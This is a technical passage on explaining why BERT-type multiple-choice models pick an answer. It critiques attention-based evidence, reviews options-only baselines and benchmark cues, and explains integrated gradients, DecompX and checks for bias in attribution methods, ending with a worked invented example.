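| | Added to the score of "milk" | Added to the score of "petrol" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drink" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
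| "cats" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| The option's own word | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The word "drink" accounts for two thirds of the score of "milk" but adds just as much to the score of "petrol", so it has no effect on the choice. The whole difference between the two scores comes from "cats". A perfect explanation of the "milk" score alone would rank "drink" first, so it would explain the choice poorly.

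Subtracting one attention map from the other does not solve this, because "drink" could have different attention weights in the two passes and still add 3.0 to both scores. Subtraction only works for quantities in units of the score.

*Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension* uses only the attention weights from the correct option's pass. It compares the weights on the passage with human readers' attention, which does not require the other options. The same weights could not explain why the model preferred that option.

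### A test on CommonsenseQA

*On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, by Cui, Cheng and colleagues, contains the most detailed comparison of attention between answer options. It examines whether BERT answers commonsense questions by using commonsense knowledge or by exploiting accidental patterns in the data.

The comparison uses CommonsenseQA, a dataset built from ConceptNet, which is a database of everyday facts, such as that a bird can be located in the countryside. Each question is about one concept, such as "bird", and has five candidate answers. Three have the same relation to the question concept in ConceptNet, for example "cage", "windowsill" and "countryside", and one of these three is correct. The other two have no link to the question concept.

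Cui and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with per-option scoring, using the final [CLS] vector. The model answered 58.6% of 1,147 questions correctly. For every head, they then measured the average attention weight from the answer's tokens to the question concept's tokens in each of the five passes. They recorded how often the model chose the option with the highest average. If this weight and the model's choice were unrelated, this would happen about 20% of the time. For comparison, they did the same with the weight from the answer's tokens to [CLS].

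They repeated both measurements with attribution scores from integrated gradients, which estimate how much each attention weight contributed to the model's output. A second model, with only its output layer trained on the task, shows what the pre-trained encoder does by itself. This model answered 39.2% of the questions correctly. The table gives the match with the model's choice, averaged over the 12 heads of the top layer, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

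| Link | Fine-tuned BERT | Only the output layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to question concept, attention | 45.9% (32.0 to 54.1) | 28.4% (16.0 to 36.9) |
| Answer to [CLS], attention | 18.9% (8.9 to 56.2) | 10.8% (3.3 to 43.9) |
| Answer to question concept, attribution | 35.7% (22.9 to 52.1) | |
| Answer to [CLS], attribution | 29.8% (20.1 to 49.6) | |

Cui and colleagues concluded that BERT relies on commonsense links for its decisions and that fine-tuning strengthens this reliance. They point out that the link to the question concept matches the choice much better than the link to [CLS], although the model computes its score from [CLS].

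The averages overstate that contrast. The best single match in the table, 56.2%, comes from a link to [CLS]. Ten of the other eleven heads fall below 20% on this link, some far below. With 1,147 questions, chance alone rarely moves a rate of 20% by more than about 2.5 points, so a match of 8.9% means that the model chooses the option with the strongest link in that head less often than chance would predict. The average of 18.9% combines strong relationships in opposite directions, so it does not show that the link to [CLS] is unrelated to the choice.

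The link to [CLS] also varies between training runs. Over the five runs in the paper's appendix, its average ranges from about 11% to 23%, while the average for the link to the question concept ranges from about 42% to 46%. The appendix prints the same top-layer figures for the [CLS] link in the fourth and fifth runs, so there may be only four separate results for that link.

### More matching heads, higher accuracy

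For each question, Cui and colleagues also counted how many of the 12 top-layer heads had their strongest link to the question concept in the pass for the correct option. The table shows the model's accuracy for each count.

| Heads whose strongest link is in the correct option's pass | Questions (attention) | Model's accuracy | Questions (attribution) | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 21% | 89 | 10% |
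| 1 | 135 | 28% | 114 | 23% |
| 2 | 119 | 52% | 148 | 51% |
| 3 | 132 | 54% | 156 | 56% |
| 4 | 93 | 62% | 207 | 67% |
| 5 | 106 | 66% | 171 | 73% |
| 6 | 88 | 68% | 119 | 82% |
| 7 | 69 | 78% | 85 | 82% |
| 8 | 63 | 83% | 43 | 75% |
| 9 | 57 | 93% | 13 | 85% |
| 10 | 47 | 89% | | |
| 11 | 44 | 98% | | |
| 12 | 36 | 100% | | |

The trend is steep, and Cui and colleagues take it as evidence that using commonsense links leads to better predictions. But it would also appear if the links were correlated with the model's choice but didn't influence it. Many heads would then favor the correct option mainly when the model chose it.

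In the published attention figures, the strongest links follow the model's choice almost as closely when it is wrong as when it is right. An average head had its strongest link in the chosen option's pass 49% of the time when the model was right and 42% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, the strongest link was in the correct option's pass only 21% of the time.

This is compatible with a model that relies on associations between concepts, some of them misleading, but it is weaker evidence that the links represent correct knowledge. A ConceptNet link could not identify the right answer, because two of the wrong options have the same relation to the question concept as the right one.

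Cui and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the model reached its accuracy by choosing the answer that most often appears with the question concept. In a million Wikipedia documents, the correct answer appeared with the question concept more often than the other answers did for only 18.2% of questions. Only 15.8% of the test questions' concept pairs also appeared as correct pairs in the training data, so the model had limited opportunity to memorise them.

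### Whether the top-layer links can affect the score

As shown earlier, only the [CLS] rows of the last layer's attention matrices can affect a score computed from the final [CLS] vector. The weights that the answer's tokens assign are in other rows, so the 45.9% match cannot show that the model used those weights.

This result holds for the question concept in either direction, because the weights from the question concept to the answer are also outside the [CLS] rows. Direction does matter for the comparison with [CLS]. The paper defines the weights as going from the answer to [CLS], and these cannot affect the score, but weights from [CLS] to the answer could.

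A correlation can still arise because both sets of weights depend on the same vectors. Earlier layers may already have combined information about the question and the answer in these vectors before they enter the last layer. [CLS] collects this information, and the output layer turns it into a score. The answer's tokens compute their own weights from the same vectors, using the same query and key matrices, so those weights can reflect how well the option fits without affecting the score.

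The attribution figures are harder to explain. If the score does not depend on a weight, the gradient with respect to that weight is exactly zero, and so is the weight's attribution. All five options should then tie in every head of the last layer. Breaking ties by a fixed rule would give every head the same match rate with the model's choice, and breaking them at random would give a rate of about 20%. The reported figures for the question concept, however, range from 22.9% to 52.1%.

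One possible explanation is that the attributions come from an earlier layer. An earlier version of the paper numbers the layers from 1 to 12 and the final version numbers them from 0 to 11, so the reported layer could be off by one. But the appendix lists attention results for all 12 layers, and its top-layer figures match the main results, so such an error could affect only the attributions. A reversed direction could explain the non-zero attributions for [CLS] but not those for the question concept. The cause is unclear from the paper's description. If the attributions come from an earlier layer, they are better evidence of use than the top-layer attention weights, because the answer's rows can affect the score from that layer.

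### Results from other layers

The answer's rows can influence the score in the first 11 layers, through the routes described earlier, so a match there would be more relevant than one in layer 12. In the fine-tuned model, the average match over five runs is 19% to 22% in layers 1 to 10 and 25% in layer 11. It rises to 44% in layer 12, the only layer where the link cannot affect the score. However, a layer's average can obscure a few important heads. Two heads in layer 11 reach about 34% and 35%, so the first 11 layers may still contain some links that the model uses.

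Cui and colleagues also trained separate models that compute the score from the [CLS] vector of an earlier layer. The table shows some of these models, with layers numbered from 1.

| Layer that supplies the [CLS] vector | Accuracy | Average match in that layer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58.6% | 45.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 26.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 27.9% |
| 8 | 49.4% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 40.3% | 34.1% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 32.5% |
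| 1 | 23.0% | 19.5% |

Moving the output layer from layer 12 to layer 11 lowers accuracy by only 2 points but lowers the match by 19. The model that uses layer 4 has a higher match than the one that uses layer 11, although it is 16 points less accurate. Good answers evidently don't require a strong link. Cui and colleagues conclude more cautiously from the first comparison that these links account for only part of the knowledge useful for the task.

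### What removing heads adds

The pruning experiment is the only one in the study that changes the model and observes the result. Cui and colleagues ranked the heads in each layer by how well each head's attributions for the link to the question concept performed. They then removed heads in order of rank by setting their outputs to zero. Accuracy fell as they removed more heads, and fell much faster when they started with the highest-ranked ones.

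The highest-ranked heads therefore matter more for accuracy than the lowest-ranked ones, which correlations alone could not show. But removing a head removes everything it does. In the last layer, any loss of accuracy must come from removing the head's [CLS] row and the values it collects, not from removing the answer's link to the question concept.

In earlier layers, the loss could come from the commonsense link or equally from any other information the head moves. The ranking also uses gradients of the model's output, which may favour heads that are important for other reasons. A fairer comparison would rank heads by their general importance for the score and check whether the strength of the commonsense link predicts anything beyond that.

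A more direct experiment would leave every head in place and block only the attention weights from the answer to the question concept, one layer at a time. As a control, the experimenter would block equally large weights from the answer to other question words. If accuracy fell clearly more when the weights to the concept were blocked, the model would depend on that link. In layer 12, neither change should affect any score, so testing that layer would also check that the code uses the intended rows and layer.

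## Testing what a winning score depends on

Blocking an attention weight tests one link inside a model. To find out which words a winning score depends on, an analyst can change the words and recompute the scores. The four-step procedure below starts with the dataset, narrows to a single question and ends with a check on the explanation method.

### Step 1: score the options without the question

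If a model can pick the right options without the question, the options probably contain cues to the answer. To test this, a developer trains a separate copy of the encoder on the options alone, in the form "[CLS] milk [SEP]", and compares its accuracy on options from new questions with chance. Deleting the question from the input of a model already trained with questions is quicker, but that model's training included no such inputs, so low accuracy might only be a result of the unfamiliar format.

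In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) used this test on a task where BERT's accuracy looked too good. Each example gives a claim, a reason and two statements, and the model has to pick the one that connects the reason to the claim. For the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google", the right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT scored each option separately.

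The strongest cue in the statements was the word "not". In 64% of the examples it appeared in only one of the two statements, and that statement was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao balanced the cues by adding a copy of each test example with the claim negated, which makes the other statement right. A model that ignores the claim makes the same choice both times, so it gets exactly half of the balanced test right. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-large over 20 training runs.

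| Input and test | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Full input, original test | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Statements alone, original test | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Full input, balanced test | 53.3% | 50.5% |

People without training averaged 79.8% on the original test, so BERT's best run had seemed close to human level. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The balanced test is strong evidence for this, at least for models trained on these 1,210 examples. The options-only runs are weaker evidence. They leave six points of the best run's accuracy unaccounted for, which Niven and Kao attribute to cues in the reason and the claim, but adding either one to the options lowered the median accuracy.

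SWAG, the sentence-completion dataset described earlier, has a similar history. BERT-large answered 86.3% of its test questions correctly, while a human expert got 85.0% on a sample of 100. The expert's figure has a sampling error of almost 4 points, so BERT's lead meant little, but it did seem to match people. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) then retrained BERT-large on reduced versions of the questions, where random guessing would get 25% right.

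| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings alone | 74.8% |
| Endings alone, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |

People had written SWAG's right endings and a language model the wrong ones, so BERT could often tell them apart by style. Zellers and colleagues built a successor, HellaSwag, with a better text generator, and used BERT-large to select wrong endings that it could not easily reject. People answered 95.6% of the new questions correctly, while BERT-large trained on HellaSwag answered 47.3%. BERT-large trained on SWAG instead got 34.6%, close to the score of the BERT model in the calibration study described earlier. The 47.3% understates BERT's general ability because the wrong endings were chosen to be hard for BERT. When the smaller BERT-base was used to select them, BERT-large reached 63%.

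These figures describe models from 2018, but researchers still use options-only tests to check benchmarks. HellaSwag also has cues in its options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on the options alone and reached 87% on HellaSwag. They reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset meant to be free of such problems. On MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with ten options per question, the same model scored 23% when simply prompted with the options and 41% after fine-tuning on them. A low options-only score may therefore mean that the test missed cues in the options.

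Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone doesn't stop other models from guessing answers to the rest. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges and discarded those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer without seeing the question. When shown only the options for the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

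An options-only score above chance can also come from favoring one position. In Ovcharov's test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% by answering A on 92% of the questions, when A was right 29% of the time. Plain per-option scoring avoids this problem, but for a joint scorer, the tester should put the right answer in each position equally often.

*From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the best current models can reconstruct about 25% of medical exam questions from the answer options alone. When they do, their success comes from knowing or inferring the question, not from a flaw in the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking benchmarks, therefore asks the model to guess the question as well as the answer.

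A model given the full input may not use a particular cue, even if that cue is enough to get the right answer. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this with RoBERTa on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa was right 70% of the time with the second sentence alone and 91% with both. Srikanth and Rudinger took 300 examples that a simple model or one with partial input had answered correctly, and rewrote the first sentence of each to change the label. For example, where the second sentence was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the first sentence from a green field to the Sahara.

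A model that relied on the second sentence alone would have kept its old answers. RoBERTa gave the new label about 73% of the time, so it mostly used both sentences. The rate varied from 90% when the label changed from "contradicts" to "follows" down to 42% when it changed from "neither" to "follows". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that models trained on the full input sometimes rely on cues in only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

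An options-only test should therefore come with a second test that keeps the options but edits the question so that a different option becomes right. BERT failed this kind of test on arguments, and RoBERTa mostly passed it on sentence pairs. The amount of training data may partly explain the difference, since RoBERTa learned from about 570,000 sentence pairs.

### Step 2: choose the difference to explain

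For a single question, we need to explain the difference between the winner's score and the runner-up's, because a word can raise both scores equally without affecting which answer wins. The table gives invented scores for two answers to "what do cats drink?", before and after deleting a word.

| Question | "milk" | "petrol" | Difference | Probability of "milk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 79% |
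| Without "drink" | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 79% |
| Without "cats" | 2.9 | 3.1 | −0.2 | 45% |

Deleting "drink" lowers the scores of "milk" and "petrol" by 2.3 each, so the choice stays the same. Deleting "cats" lowers the "milk" score by only 0.3. It changes the choice because it also raises the "petrol" score by 1.2, and an explanation of the "milk" score alone would not include that increase.

The winner's probability depends on the rival's score as well as its own, but it changes little when the winner is far ahead. If a deletion reduces the difference between the two scores from 6 to 4, the probability falls from 99.8% to 98.2%. The same drop of 2, from 1 to −1, lowers the probability from 73% to 27%. With three or more options, the probability also depends on the scores of the others.

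An explanation of the difference between two options' scores applies only to those two options. The word "cats" in the input may explain why "milk" scores higher than "petrol" but not why it scores higher than "water". The analyst should name both options and keep comparing the same two, even if an edit to the input gives another option the highest score.

### Step 3: measure the effect of each word

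The most direct method is the blank-out test. The analyst replaces one word with the [MASK] token, recomputes the difference between the scores, and subtracts it from the original difference. The analyst must replace a question word in both passes, but an option's own word only in the pass that contains it.

Blanking one word at a time is misleading when the answer depends on a combination of words. If either of two words is enough to support the answer, blanking one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. If both words are necessary, blanking either one removes the whole effect, so the test counts that effect twice. Blanking both words at once reveals both situations.

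Using [MASK] can also distort the result. Fine-tuning usually includes no [MASK] tokens, so the scores may change just because the input is unusual. In "what do cats [MASK]?", BERT may also infer "drink" from the rest of the sentence, so the test would understate that word's effect. Repeating the test with ordinary replacement words, such as "dogs" for "cats", shows whether the result depends on using [MASK].

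Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, were worried about unnatural inputs in such tests and proposed a method based on gradients instead. The gradient at the actual input can be close to zero even for an important word, for example where the tanh in BERT's pooler has flattened out. Their method, integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input, the baseline, to the actual one:

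IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα

Here x contains the tokens' starting vectors, x' is the baseline, and F is the output to explain. A token's attribution is the sum of IG_i over the 768 numbers in its starting vector. The attributions of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(x').

Suppose two words work together in the score, as in F = x_1 × x_2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 2). On the line between them, the gradient for x_1 rises from 0 to 2, so its average is 1, and the attribution is 1 × 1 = 1. The gradient for x_2 rises from 0 to 1, so its average is 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The two attributions add up to the output, 2. A blank-out test would give each input the full 2.

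The method also works for a difference between scores. It is linear, so a question word's attribution for the difference is its attribution for the winner's score minus its attribution for the runner-up's. A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error below 5%, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up correctly.

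The result depends on the baseline, which should carry no information and give an output near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues used zero vectors for text. For BERT-type models, *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends the [MASK] vector, because the padding token's vector is untrained and could happen to lie close to that of a particular word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the model's output for mask and padding baselines. At 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. At 10 tokens, the output for masks was still 0.48, so a short masked input is not fully neutral.

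A score difference largely avoids this problem. If the two options have the same number of tokens and the baseline masks every word, both passes receive the same input at the baseline, so the difference there is exactly zero. The baseline can keep the [CLS] and [SEP] tokens unchanged, as in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), so their attributions are zero.

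Integrated gradients also uses some unnatural inputs. A point halfway between the vectors for [MASK] and "cats" corresponds to no token, and the gradients there may be unlike those for real text. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* reduces the problem by moving one word's vector at a time and leaving the others unchanged. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists eight versions of integrated gradients, which differ in the baseline, the number of steps, and whether F is a score or a probability. Anyone who reports attributions should state these settings.

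### Splitting the [CLS] vector among the words

Another approach follows each word's share through the network. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, represent every hidden vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token. At the start, each position's vector belongs entirely to its own token. The method then takes the parts through each component of the model:

1. In attention, it multiplies the parts by the model's actual attention weights and transforms them like ordinary hidden vectors.
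2. At a residual connection, it adds each token's old and new parts.
3. In layer normalisation, it normalises each part separately, as Kobayashi and colleagues did.
4. In the feed-forward block, it replaces the GELU function with a straight line through zero and the actual output, then multiplies every part by the slope of that line.
5. It applies the same steps to the pooler and the output layer, which leaves one number per token.

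DecompX's numbers add up exactly to the score. In an earlier example, "drink" and "milk" each added 1 to the input of a GELU unit, whose output was 1.95. DecompX multiplies each word's input by the slope, 1.95 / 2, so each word gets about 0.98, half of their joint effect. It also divides the model's biases among the tokens, using a rule that Modarressi and colleagues chose partly because it worked well in preliminary tests.

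Modarressi and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuned BERT-base models by masking the words it ranked highest. The table shows how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over different shares of masked words. A larger fall is better. ALTI, an earlier method, combines attention contributions with rollout.

| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Logical relation (MNLI) | Does a text answer a question? (QNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
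|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX did best on all four tasks, and leaving out the output layer hurt its results more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks or the biases. The comparison puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage, though. Modarressi and colleagues used a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps, and reduced each token's result to its length, which discards the sign. A word that counted against the predicted class could therefore rank as highly as one that supported it.

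DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed. If "cats" affects the score by changing how much weight [CLS] gives to "milk", DecompX attributes that effect to "milk". A blank-out test would include it in the result for "cats", so the two methods can give different results even when neither contains an error. To find a word's contribution to the difference between the winning and runner-up scores, the analyst subtracts its number in the runner-up's pass from its number in the winner's.

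### Step 4: check the explanation method

An attribution method can give certain words or positions higher scores whatever the model does. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tested six methods on BERT and ModernBERT, using sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over many texts no position or token should have had the highest attribution more often than the others. The study recorded the token with the highest attribution in each text, then measured how far the results were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1. The table shows the averages over the six methods, with ten fine-tuned copies of each model.

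| Tokens in the texts | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Word bias, BERT | Word bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Many punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT's explanations tended to have less position bias but more word bias. The plain gradient usually had the most position bias. On the texts with full stops and commas, its position bias was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for integrated gradients.

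Some of this bias could come from the models, because a model trained on random labels may still respond more strongly to some positions. But the methods gave different results for the same model, so at least part of the bias comes from the methods. The method that differed most from the others in which positions it favored was also the most biased in all six combinations of model and dataset. A result that only one method produces is therefore more suspect.

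The study also used real text. Each positive example joined three sentences that all expressed a cause. The models saw the sentences in every order, so the top word should have come from each position equally often. For BERT, it came from the last sentence slightly too often. In a multiple-choice input the option comes last, so a similar bias could exaggerate the importance of the option's words. An analyst can test for this by recording which positions rank first across many questions.

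A test with random weights shows whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and working down through the encoder, and recomputes the explanation after each change. If the words keep nearly the same ranking, the explanation does not reflect the training. A plot of [CLS] attention fails at the first step because it doesn't use the output layer. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a method that produces noise would also give different rankings.

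The analyst should also fine-tune the model several times with different random seeds, because a single run can fail. In Niven and Kao's experiments, 5 of 20 copies of BERT-large failed to train and stayed near chance. If equally accurate copies produce different explanations, each explanation describes one copy rather than a general way of solving the task. It could still be correct for that copy, so disagreement between seeds does not prove that the explanation method is wrong.

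### An invented example

Suppose a per-option model is asked "What should you not put in a microwave?" and the options are "a metal fork" and "a glass bowl". It scores the fork 3.1 and the bowl 1.0, so it picks the right answer and assigns it a probability of 89%. All numbers in this example are invented.

A copy of the model trained only on the answer options gets 58% of the two-option test questions right, against 50% for guessing, so the options contain some cues to the right answer. For this question, the copy scores the fork 0.8 higher than the bowl. The analyst then changes the question to "What should you put in a microwave?", which makes the bowl the right answer. The full model still scores the fork higher, at 2.6 to the bowl's 0.9.

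**Step 2.** The quantity to explain is the difference between the fork's score and the bowl's, which is 2.1 for the original question.

In step 3, the analyst blanks out one word at a time and also computes integrated gradients for the difference between the two options' scores. Both options have three tokens, so this difference is zero for the fully masked baseline.

| Blanked word | Fork | Bowl | Difference | Blank-out effect | Integrated gradients |
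|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | | |
| "put" | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "microwave" | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| "metal" | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The remaining words have a combined attribution of 0.2, which brings the total for integrated gradients to the expected 2.1. Blanking "put" lowers the fork's score by 0.9 but has no effect on the choice. Blanking "microwave" and "metal" together lowers the difference by 2.3, while their separate effects add up to 3.4, so part of the effect depends on both words being present.

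**Step 4.** When the analyst gives the output layer random weights, the new attributions have a rank correlation of only 0.1 with the old ones, so the explanation depends on the trained output layer. The analyst also fine-tunes ten copies of the model. In nine, "metal" and "microwave" have the largest attributions, and the same nine choose the fork for both versions of the question.

The fork therefore gets the winning score mainly because the question mentions a microwave and the option mentions metal. The word "not" has almost no effect on the score, so the model's right answer to the original question is no evidence that it understood the question.
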